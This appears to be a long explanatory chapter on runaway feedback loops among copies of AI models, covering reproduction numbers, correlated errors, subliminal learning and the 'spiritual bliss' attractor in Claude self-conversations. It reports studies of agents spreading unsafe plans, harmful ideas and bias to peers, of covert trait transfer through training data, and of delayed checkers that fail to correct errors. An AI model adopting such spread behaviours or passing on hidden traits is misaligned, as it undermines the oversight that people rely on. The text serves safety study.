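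These differences matter when adapting a biological stopping mechanism for AI agents. A stray ant can lead others out of a bad trail, but a stray heartbeat can start a dangerous rhythm. Scent draws more ants to a path they have just used, while heart tissue that has just fired has a refractory period, when it briefly can't carry another signal. The table compares the three cases with the ant mill.

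| Case | Reinforcing step | Normal brake | Why the brake is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant mill | Each lap adds scent to the circle | Stronger trails lead ants back to the nest or food | The group has lost contact with those trails |
| Locust band | Crowding draws locusts together, and each one follows or flees its neighbours | Solitary locusts avoid one another | Scarce food forces them together |
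| Cytokine storm | Cytokines and damaged tissue activate cells that release more cytokines | Interleukin-10 and regulatory T cells calm the response | Cells resist interleukin-10 and regulatory T cells become exhausted |
| Re-entrant heart rhythm | Each cell sets off the next one around a closed path | Cells that have just fired can't fire again | The wave returns after the cells have recovered |

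## When does a small deviation grow instead of dying out?

A deviation grows if the loop gain, g, is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1:

x(t+1) = g · x(t)

Here x(t) is the size of the deviation after t trips round the loop, so x(t) = g^t · x(0). If g is 0.9, a deviation of 100 shrinks to about 12 in twenty trips. If g is 1.1, it grows to about 670. Whether a deviation grows or shrinks doesn't depend on its starting size. At g = 1.1, a deviation that starts one tenth as large reaches the same size about 24 trips later.

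When a loop has several steps, its gain is the product of the factors by which each step multiplies the deviation. The loop as a whole can therefore enlarge the deviation even if one step shrinks it.

### The $23.7 million book

Two booksellers on Amazon produced a loop of this kind in 2011, which the biologist Michael Eisen described in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). A member of his lab wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

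Eisen watched the page and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's price rose to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Eisen guessed that profnath wanted to be just the cheapest, while bordeebook didn't own the book and would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order. The gain for one full round was

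g = 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

Both prices therefore rose by about 27% a day, doubling roughly every three days. Bordeebook's price was $3,536,675.57 when Eisen saw it on the second day, and eight rounds of growth at this rate bring it to within about $50 of its peak of $23,698,655.93.

Profnath's undercutting slowed the rise, but it took only 0.17% off a price that bordeebook then raised by 27%. To stop the rise, profnath would have had to charge less than 1/1.270589, or 78.7%, of bordeebook's price, a discount of more than 21%.

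On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Eisen assumed somebody had finally noticed. Resetting a price removes the accumulated deviation but doesn't change the gain, so with the same two multipliers, profnath's price would have passed $1.7 million again in about six weeks. A maximum price in either program would have prevented that.

### How many copies each copy brings in

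When a behaviour spreads among copies of a model, it is often easier to count the affected copies than to measure a deviation. The reproduction number, R, has three factors:

R = readers per trace × chance that a reader adopts × rounds an affected copy stays active

The formula assumes that an affected copy leaves one trace per round. If 20 copies read each trace, 10% of them adopt the behaviour, and an affected copy stays active for one round, then R = 20 × 0.10 × 1 = 2. The first copy affects two others, those two affect four more, and the behaviour spreads. If only 4% adopt it, R is 0.8 and the behaviour dies out.

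It can still affect several copies first. One seed brings in 0.8 copies on average, those bring in 0.64, and so on. The total, including the seed, is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

*Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) applies the same formula to animal diseases that infect people but can't yet spread well among them. Outbreak sizes vary widely around the average of five. In the example, 44% of seeds bring in no others (0.96^20), so some of the other outbreaks must be much larger than five.

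*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to agents that pick up an unsafe plan. It multiplies the chance that a recipient adopts the plan by the number of times an affected agent hands its work to others before it corrects itself or someone shuts it down. But a trace on a shared record can keep spreading the plan after the copy that left it has stopped. In that case, the formula should use the lifetime of the trace instead of the time the copy stays affected.

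A behaviour that would otherwise die out can spread if it stays active for more rounds. With 20 readers, a 4% chance of adoption per round and ten active rounds, the formula gives R = 8 if the readers are new in every round. If the same 20 copies come back each time, each has a 34% chance (1 − 0.96^10) of adopting the behaviour at some point, and R is about 6.7.

R shows whether a behaviour spreads, while g shows how fast. Suppose an affected copy brings in r others per round and stays active for D rounds on average. The number of active copies then changes each round by the factor

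g = 1 + r − 1/D,

because r new copies join for each active one and a fraction 1/D of the active ones stop. This is above 1 exactly when r × D, which is R, is above 1. If r is 2 and D is 1, the number of active copies doubles every round. If r is 0.2 and D is 10, R is still 2, but doubling takes about seven rounds, which leaves more time to react.

Copies with different jobs can form a loop like the one between the booksellers. Suppose an average of four reviewing copies accept an error from each affected drafting copy, and each reviewer passes it on to an average of 0.3 drafting copies. One trip round the loop then turns one affected drafting copy into 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so the error spreads even though each reviewer passes it to fewer than one copy on average.

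### How often a seed appears

A behaviour that a single copy almost never shows can be likely to appear in at least one copy in a large group. If each of 10,000 copies independently deviates with probability 1 in 10,000, the chance that none of them does is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If every copy has a second opportunity to deviate, that chance rises to about 86%.

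Tests on single copies can easily miss such a rare behaviour. Wu and colleagues point out that twenty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9%, at the 95% confidence level. By the same calculation, showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

Making seeds rarer delays an outbreak but doesn't make it smaller. Halving the rate in the example lowers the chance of a seed from 63% to 39% per opportunity. R stays the same, so a seed that appears spreads as well as before. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend reducing contact between agents and adoption by recipients, as well as preventing the first failure.

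The 63% figure assumes that the copies deviate independently. A shared prompt or a common fault can make many of them deviate at once. In the extreme case, all 10,000 copies deviate together or not at all. The average number of seeds is still one, but seeds now appear in only 1 in 10,000 cases, and in those cases all 10,000 copies are seeds.

### Saturation

A behaviour can't keep doubling in a group of fixed size, because more and more of the copies exposed to it have already adopted it. The current reproduction number is roughly R times the share of copies still unaffected. With R = 2, it falls to 1 when half the group has adopted the behaviour. Those copies still spread it to some others, so about 80% of the group eventually adopts it.

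The table shows outcomes for 10,000 copies when 20 random copies read each trace and an affected copy stays active for one round. An outbreak "takes off" if it doesn't die out by chance while it is still small.

| Readers who adopt | R | Chance that one seed takes off | Copies affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.5 | 0% | 2 on average |
| 4% | 0.8 | 0% | 5 on average |
| 4.5% | 0.9 | 0% | 10 on average |
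| 5.5% | 1.1 | 18% | About 1,800 if it takes off |
| 7.5% | 1.5 | 60% | About 5,800 if it takes off |
| 10% | 2.0 | 82% | About 8,000 if it takes off |

Adoption rises by one percentage point between the third and fourth rows, and the behaviour goes from affecting ten copies on average to sometimes affecting 1,800. A developer who measured the adoption rate to within one point could not tell which outcome to expect.

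The chance that a deviation grows also depends on how evenly copies spread the behaviour. In Arinaminpathy and McLean's model, the infectious period varies by chance, so some people infect many others and some infect nobody. They put the chance that an outbreak starting from one case dies out at 1/R, which is 50% for R = 2, compared with 18% in the table's last row. In the simulated attacks of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a few agents also did most of the spreading.

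A deviation can stop growing because few unaffected copies remain, but by then it has affected much of the group. In *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures*, simulated outbreaks among 50 people ended because most transmissions eventually went to people who had already been infected. A slowdown in the spread is therefore weak evidence that the copies are correcting themselves.

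### Why a late brake can cause oscillation

A brake that responds to old information can push a process past its target. Suppose that 100 too many copies are working on one queue of tasks. Each round, a supervising program moves away as many copies as the excess it sees, but its figures are two rounds old. The excess then goes

100, 0, −100, −200, −200, −100, 100, 300, 400, …

The program keeps moving copies away after the excess has gone because its figures are out of date. Later it sends too many back, and the swings get larger. If it moves only half the excess shown in its figures, the swings peak at about −75, 56 and −41, and gradually fade.

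Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, uses an equation of this kind for agents that repeat a false claim while a checker tries to correct them:

x(t+1) = a · x(t) − b · x(t−d)

Here a is the share of the error that would remain without correction, b is the strength of the correction, and d is the delay in rounds. A longer delay requires a weaker correction for the error to settle. When a is 1, b must be below 1 for a delay of one round, below 0.618 for two rounds and below about 0.15 for ten.

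Itkin's limits are for errors that fade or persist by themselves. If an error grows by itself, so that a is above 1, the correction must also be strong enough to outweigh the growth. For the same equation, some strength b can do both only if

a < 1 + 1/d.

A correction proportional to the deviation can't control a deviation that doubles every round if the correction is delayed by one round. The book price grew by a factor of 1.268 a day, so a proportional correction could have controlled it with a delay of three days but not four. Resetting the price by hand doesn't have this limit, because it removes the whole deviation at once.

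Experiments have found oscillations from delayed negative feedback in several cell systems, including one that involves the protein p53, according to *How time delay and network design shape response patterns*. *Loop analysis of blood pressure/volume homeostasis* finds that a mathematical model of blood pressure control is stable when its responses are weak but oscillates when they exceed a certain strength.

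The evidence from language models is less clear. In one set of experiments, Itkin had models revise numerical estimates while an outside program calculated the corrections. In five of the six models, errors varied more when the delay was longer. A larger study with 400 factual questions did not show whether delay made errors more or less variable, largely because the agents often declined to answer.

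Punishment can produce the same pattern as correction. In the model from *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), also by Itkin, agents gain from breaking a rule, and an institution punishes them based on an out-of-date alarm signal. When the delay exceeds a critical length, rule-breaking rises and falls in waves because agents take advantage of the periods when the alarm is low. These waves stay within limits rather than growing indefinitely.

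### Why removing the seed may not undo the outcome

A group can have more than one attractor, and each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it. If a seed pushes a group from one basin into another, the group may not return even after the seed disappears. Similarly, colonies of the ant *Lasius niger* kept using a poor feeder after a better one appeared.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how copies of a model choose between two opinions, A and B, when they can see what the rest of the group has chosen. They found that the probability of choosing A follows

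P(A) = ½ · (1 + tanh[c · (m + h)]).

Here m is the share of the group that supports A minus the share that supports B, c is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own leaning toward A. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

In a group of 50 copies with c = 2 and h = 0.1, a copy chooses A about 60% of the time when the group is evenly split, and the group drifts until about 49 copies support A. But if more than about 30 support B at the start, conformity outweighs each copy's own leaning toward A, and the group settles with about 48 for B. Reversing that would require switching about 19 copies to A at once. Hiding the other copies' choices would also work in this model, because each copy would then follow its own leaning.

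A stronger leaning can remove the second basin. If h is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the group returns to A from any starting point.

De Marzo and colleagues showed both outcomes with actual models. In one test, 50 agents favoured "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". The researchers added 35 stubborn agents that always supported the second option, and the group switched to it and stayed there after the stubborn agents were removed. In a test on renewable versus non-renewable energy, they added 225 stubborn agents in favour of non-renewables, but the group went back to renewables once those agents were gone. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so the only record of the past was the current spread of opinions.

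A group can also get stuck because its members find a belief easier to keep than to adopt. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) gave 30 agents a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston. They slowly raised the number of committed agents, which always believed the claim, then lowered that number to zero. Once all the agents had accepted the claim, they kept believing it even with no committed agents left. The gap between the number of committed agents needed to establish a claim and the number needed to maintain it was widest for the least plausible claims. The study used small models that gave one-word answers and couldn't check the forecast, so agents with access to evidence might give up a false belief more easily.

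Chance matters most near the edge of a basin. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that some claims of middling plausibility gained wide acceptance in some runs and little in others despite identical starting conditions, so a single test run would have shown only one of these outcomes.

### What the simple models leave out

Copies often respond to several traces together, but the reproduction number R is calculated as if each reading of a trace were a separate chance of adoption. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's tests, an agent needed to see about three of ten expert peers accept a plausible claim before it was more likely than not to accept it too. If the peers were unreliable, it needed more than nine. Under such a rule, a single seed would rarely spread, so a test with one seed would give an R below 1 even if several seeds close together could start an outbreak.

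The pattern of contacts matters for the same reason. A borderline claim reached 67% of agents on average when their contacts tended to be connected to one another, compared with 43% when agents had the same number of contacts but mostly at random. In a tight cluster, an agent is more likely to hear the claim from several contacts. The basic formula for R gives the same value for both networks.

The chance of adoption also varies with the reader's situation. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked a model whether it would share a political post that some of its contacts had shared. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared the post, the model did so at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, which is the same fraction, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

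Ignoring these differences can make a prediction wrong. When Baumann and Starnini replaced the measured responses with one average curve, they predicted that a tiny seed would spread through a network with a few highly connected agents. With the full set of responses, they predicted that spreading would take a seed of 4% to 13% of the agents, which closely matched simulations in which a language model made every decision. The agents in those simulations had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers. Agents doing real work see much more, and any of it may affect whether they adopt a behaviour.

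In the models, a behaviour also stays the same as it spreads, while a real copy may pass on only part of a plan or improve it. R is fixed too, although developers can change what each copy reads during an outbreak. Wu and colleagues conclude that R has to be estimated for each deployment. A laboratory test can measure how often a model adopts a bad plan it is given, but not how many other copies will read that plan or how long the affected copy will stay active.

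## Why might copies of one model be more prone to loops than a mixed group?

Whether a behaviour spreads depends partly on the chance that a reader adopts it, and copies of one model in similar contexts have nearly the same chance. That is the starting point of an argument that groups of copies are more prone to runaway loops than groups of different models. It has three premises:

- Copies respond alike to the same trace, so one that persuades one copy will tend to persuade the rest.
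- Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.
- No member of the group has a different disposition that could break the pattern.

There is fairly good evidence for all three. The weak point is the comparison, because different models are less different than the argument assumes.

### What persuades one copy tends to persuade the rest

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave 16 models open-ended prompts, such as to name a city or a letter of the alphabet. Even with no reward for matching, two copies of every model gave the same answer much more often than two people did. When the researchers rewarded matching, copies matched 72% of the time and people 31%, although neither could communicate.

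Copies can also share a tendency to adopt or resist an idea from a peer. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues gave one agent in a group of six an idea and instructions to spread it. One harmful idea took hold among agents running three of the models they tested, while agents running three others resisted it.

Suppose 20 copies read each trace, and one model adopts a behaviour 10% of the time while another never does. If an affected copy stays active for one round, R (the average number of copies it goes on to affect) is 2 in a group running only the first model and 0 in a group running only the second. In an equal mix, about ten of the 20 readers can adopt the behaviour, so R is 1 and the number of affected copies is no longer expected to grow from a seed.

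A uniform group does better than a mixed one if it happens to run the resistant model. Mixing also helps less clearly when a behaviour spreads more strongly. If the first model adopts the behaviour 20% of the time, R is 4 in a uniform group of that model and 2 in the mixed group. The behaviour can then keep spreading in both, though it can reach at most half the copies in the mixed group.

### A shared weakness in American corn

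In 1970 a fungal disease called southern corn leaf blight destroyed about 15% of the corn crop in the United States. To produce hybrid seed, companies have to stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves, and they used to pay workers to pull off the tassels by hand. By the 1960s most companies had switched to plants with Texas cytoplasm, a trait that prevents fertile pollen. Plants inherit this trait from their mothers, and by 1970 about 85% of American corn had it.

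The same trait made the mitochondria sensitive to a toxin from one strain of the fungus. That summer, each infected plant released spores onto its neighbours, nearly all of them equally vulnerable. Seed companies went back to ordinary cytoplasm, and the threat largely passed within about two years.

The blight supports only the first premise, that a trace spreads further when nearly every recipient is susceptible to it, because corn plants don't imitate one another. It also shows that variety can be superficial. Farmers had planted many hybrids from competing companies, with different genes in the cell nucleus, but the fungus attacked the one component that the hybrids shared.

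### How much agreement is worth

Suppose that N copies each give a judgment with variance v, and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives a short derivation of how many independent judges they are worth. The variance of the copies' average is

v × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N,

whereas the average of N_eff independent judges would have variance v / N_eff. Setting the two equal gives

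N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 copies and a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the effective number of independent copies (N_eff) is 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3. Adding more copies can't raise N_eff above 1/ρ.

| Copies | N_eff if ρ = 0 | N_eff if ρ = 0.1 | N_eff if ρ = 0.3 | N_eff if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

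A copy that treats its peers as independent will therefore be too easily convinced when they agree. Suppose that ten peers, each right 60% of the time, give the same answer to a yes-or-no question with even prior odds. If the peers are independent, the odds that they are right are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. If they are worth only 2.7 independent judges, the odds are roughly 3 to 1. A copy that adopts their answer because it assumes the odds are 58 to 1 becomes the eleventh agreeing peer that the next copy sees.

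Copies can make correlated errors even if they never communicate. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) explain in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* that separate runs of a model are independent on any one question. The correlation (ρ) appears across questions, because the model is reliable on some and unreliable on others. If a model always gets the same 70% of questions right and the same 30% wrong, ρ is 1 and a thousand copies do no better than one. If it has a 70% chance of getting each question right, ρ is 0.

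Researchers tested 13 models in teams of up to 30 copies. On questions asking for a rough numerical estimate, biases shared by all copies of a model made up about 87% of the squared error, so averaging reduced the error by only about 6%. A single copy came within a factor of ten of the reference answer on 31.6% of questions, and the average of 30 copies did so on 33.4%. At least one of the 30 copies came that close on 57.3% of questions, but the teams had no way to pick out the good answer.

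Copies' answers can become even more alike when the copies see one another's work. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Bertalanič and Fortuna measured the variety in a team's answers as a number of effective agents. On hard arithmetic problems, 30 copies of a small model counted as about six effective agents when each revised its answers alone, but only 1.8 when they could see one another's answers. Copies also agree when they are all correct, but here the copies that revised alone improved at least as much as those that debated, so the debate reduced variety without making the team more accurate.

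The formula can also mislead, because very different groups can have the same N_eff. *The Phases of Hierarchy* considers agents that all give one common answer with a fixed probability and otherwise answer independently. If that probability is 0.3, then ρ is 0.3 and the formula gives 3.3 independent judges for 1,000 copies. But the copies act as 1,000 independent judges 70% of the time and as a single judge the other 30%, and for a runaway loop, the times when they act as one matter more than the average.

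N_eff also describes a single vote, but in a loop the result of each round affects the next. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) examines this in simulated financial markets, where agents with correlated errors keep changing a state they all respond to, and the errors can compound.

### Nobody to break the pattern

Beebe's army ants escaped their circle because one strayed and others followed it. Random sampling can also make one copy of a model act differently from the rest, but it may change the copy's wording without changing its judgment.

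Giving the copies different roles doesn't reliably help either. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, had copies of one model review code, one for security and others for correctness, efficiency and readability. Over several rounds, the reviewers' scores moved closer together and towards one end of the scale, then changed less and less. Some of this agreement may be legitimate, because another agent was improving the code between rounds.

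Their hiring experiment is harder to explain that way, because the résumés stayed the same. The researchers told one of the agents assessing candidates to favour stereotypical outcomes. The bias spread to the other agents and persisted after the researchers removed the agent they had instructed. Rerunning the system with different random draws produced superficial variation but didn't reduce the underlying convergence.

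Ballestero and colleagues also rewarded copies for giving different answers. The copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Their written reasoning often included the right strategy of choosing something obscure, but two copies that reason the same way can reach the same obscure answer.

### Subliminal learning

Models that start from the same weights can also influence each other through training data, which works much less well between unrelated models. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then trained a fresh instance of the same model on the rest. The new model began to name owls as its favourite animal, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning.

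One possible explanation is that copies start from the same weights. When one model learns to imitate another that began with the same weights, each training step tends to move it towards the other model in general, even on subjects the training text never mentions. In tests, no such effect appeared between models that had started from different weights.

Later work shows that a common starting point matters a great deal but isn't necessary for a preference to pass from one model to another. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small "student" models on numbers from "teacher" models that preferred a particular animal. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students in one family of models preferred that animal more strongly than any control student did, and the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had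 different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% did, and the median gain was 0.8 points. The gap was smaller in a second family, with gains of 9.6 and 2.5 points.

Skills can also pass between models built on the same base model, through training data unrelated to the skill. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that was good at counting letters answered unrelated instructions, and a student built on the same model was trained on the answers. In the best version, the student's accuracy at counting letters rose by 32.5 points to 59.8%. A student built on a different model scored 9.5%, about the same as its control.

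Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a judging model can pass a preference to a student model through the scores it gives the student's answers. They didn't detect this when the judge was built on a different model from the student.

It is less clear how easily the effect occurs in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a common method that trains only a small add-on. It also usually weakened or disappeared when the student's system prompt (its standing instructions) differed between training and testing.

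*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that LoRA causes subliminal learning. With the same data from a teacher model that preferred cats, the student named cats 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA add-on and 3% of the time with full training. But full training also passed on the preference when the researchers used far more data.

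For a runaway loop, a trait would also have to keep or gain strength as it passes from one model to the next. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a study of traits passed down through several model generations, reports that they decay slowly. It also describes earlier work on seven traits, which faded or held steady in nearly every run. In the few runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. So far, the gain of this loop seems to be at or below 1 unless something else, such as a reward, strengthens the trait.

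Subliminal learning in this form also requires training, so it can't explain how copies affect each other during a run. But Papadopoulos and colleagues cite work on a related effect between agents that only exchange messages.

### Copies are not always alike

Copies of one model often have very different contexts, and a few sentences of context can determine whether a copy adopts an idea. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents that already had a task or an identity were less susceptible to self-spreading ideas than idle ones. A short warning about such ideas made agents almost immune. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies matched each other less often when they played people with different characteristics.

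The strongest objection to treating a group of copies as a single mind is that their contexts differ. A thousand agents that have worked for days on different problems may react quite differently to the same message. But a warning sent to every copy makes the group more resistant to loops without making it more varied. And when copies read the same shared record, their contexts become more alike, just when differences would be most useful.

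Agents can also reason about the pattern they are in, which ants can't. The evidence that this helps is mixed. When Ballestero and colleagues told a model that it was playing against an identical copy, its reasoning changed but its choices hardly did. It avoided matching the copy more often when they told it to write a long list of valid answers and pick one at random. Raising the randomness of the model's output also helped, but even at extreme settings copies still matched more often than people did. Knowing about the problem seems to help mainly when it leads to a procedure that makes the copies act differently from one another.

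### Different models are not always different

Models from competing companies may be more alike than they seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice.

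Sharing wrong answers more often than random choice would predict is weak evidence that models are alike, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

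For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses per model to each one. They scored pairs of responses for similarity in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

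Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores partly reflect the shared request. Among pairs of responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request, 20% to 32% still had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. They also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. Changing the prompt reliably produced more variety.

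The effective-number formula gives similarly low numbers for mixed groups. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

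Bertalanič and Fortuna compared uniform and mixed debating teams on a hard multiple-choice test. A uniform team was equivalent to at most about 1.2 independent agents, and mixing three model families raised that limit to 1.9. Ganesh and colleagues, however, found no noticeable benefit from mixing models, because models from different families often had the same blind spots.

Choosing the models carefully helps a little more. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to measure how differently 38 models produce their text, rather than how much its meaning differs. They compressed pairs of responses together, as a zip program would. Two responses that compress much better together than separately share a lot of structure. They then subtracted the part of this similarity that length and the mix of characters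 could explain.

Pairs of models further apart on this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on ten sets of test questions, though the link was modest. Groups of five models chosen to be as different as possible gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou think the gain is small partly because existing models are so similar.

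But even correlated models may rarely all fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows that correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to tell how often the whole group is wrong together. On 130 graduate-level science questions, the 52 models never all got the same question wrong. On a set of mathematics problems, all the models were wrong together about 5% of the time. A mixed group will therefore often include a model that could object to a mistake, but the others still have to recognise that the objection is right.

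Models that share wrong answers can still differ in which ideas they adopt from their peers, and a loop depends on their adopting the same ideas. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, models differed sharply in whether they adopted a harmful idea, so mixing them could have slowed its spread. Harmless ideas spread much more widely across the same models. Mixing may therefore help least when a deviation looks harmless to every model in the group.

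## What happens when copies feed only on each other's output?

The simplest loop to set up is a conversation between two copies of a model that have no task. After the opening prompt, each copy reads only what the two of them have written. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic described such conversations in its system card for Claude Opus 4. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model.)

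### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

The prompts were short and open, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly blank messages. Anthropic called this end state the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

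The 90% figure applies only to the talk of consciousness, though people sometimes quote it for the whole progression. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations that Anthropic analysed, about 96 times in each on average. The details of the ending varied much more. One conversation contained the spiral emoji 2,725 times, about nine tenths of the emoji's total across all 200.

The copies sometimes drifted the same way when they were given a task or role. In Anthropic's automated audits, another program assigned the model a task or role and looked for bad behaviour. About 13% of these audits reached the bliss state within 50 turns. In one, the model began by planning a criminal network and ended by writing short verses about emptiness.

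When the copies could end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns on average. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually had not reached the spiritual phase. So the bliss state depended on software that kept prompting the copies for replies after they would have stopped.

### How the ending changed from model to model

Anthropic repeated the experiment with several models for its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview. It ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model and classified how they ended.

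| Model | A common ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single emoji sent back and forth | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Single emoji sent back and forth | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

By this count, the bliss state disappeared with the 4.5 generation of models. Copies also talked less about consciousness, which was the main subject in 72% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4 but in fewer than 5% for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. In one Mythos Preview conversation, the copies wrote a sonnet together and tried to say goodbye. One promised to let the other have the last word, but they kept exchanging emoji and farewells.

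The pattern that the copies settle into therefore depends on the model, and a developer can change it without removing the loop. Copies of newer models still became repetitive, but in a different way. In some conversations, the copies began by inventing a small project, but it faded within a few turns. Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have no section on such conversations.

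Studies conflict on when the bliss state disappeared. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five conversations of 60 messages with each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one model each from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba reached the bliss state in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not reach it.

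Part of the disagreement may come from definitions. Anthropic counted capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji as bliss and put exchanges of single emoji in a separate category. Lopez-Sola and colleagues counted any conversation that a judging model placed in a "spiritual/meditative" or "symbolic compression" phase, which could include some of those emoji exchanges. The prompts also differed. Still, the result held for models from four developers, so the state is unlikely to be peculiar to Anthropic's training.

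The bliss state isn't obviously harmful. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed finished conversations in a model's context and then sent it dangerous requests. Models that had often complied with such requests gave safe responses more often, especially after conversations that had ended in bliss. But most of the bliss conversations came from different models than the other conversations did, and for one model a conversation about arithmetic also made harmful answers less likely. The spiritual content may have had little to do with the improvement.

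### Why the conversations drift

The blogger Scott Alexander proposed the best-known explanation in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025). Alexander compares the conversations to an experiment in which people asked ChatGPT to reproduce an image, then to reproduce its copy, and so on. After many rounds, quite different pictures ended up as grotesque caricatures of Black people. Alexander guesses that the model had a slight tendency to add diversity, too weak to notice in one image, and that each round applied it again to the previous result.

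Claude might lean slightly towards spiritual subjects. Alexander suggests that Anthropic trained it to be friendly, compassionate and open-minded, and that the model filled in the rest of the character as "kind of a hippie". The lean would be undetectable in an answer about flatworm genetics, but nothing would stop it from growing in a long conversation with another copy that leans the same way.

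This process differs from a single deviation that multiplies. A simple equation for it adds a constant push, b, to the loop gain, g:

x(t+1) = g · x(t) + b

Here x is how far the conversation has drifted after t turns. Suppose the push, b, is 1 unit per turn. If g is 1, the drift reaches 50 units after 50 turns, although nothing has been amplified. If g is 0.9, the drift levels off at 10 units, where the loop loses as much each turn as the push adds. If g is 1.1, the drift passes 1,100 units within 50 turns. In all three cases, resetting the conversation would help only for a while, because the model adds a new push with every reply.

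Anthropic researchers Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish discussed the explanation in *Claude Finds God*, a 2025 interview. Bowman thought it was about right, since training makes the models warm and curious and each copy builds on the other's warmth. Fish, who was less satisfied, expected two copies to go to some extreme but was surprised that it was nearly always the same one.

The conversations described in the interview pass through distinct phases and then calm down, sometimes ending in many blank messages and a single candle emoji. This is hard to explain if each copy exaggerates what the other has just written, because the conversation should then become more and more manic. Fish pointed out that simple reinforcement of the first phase would have produced ever deeper philosophy.

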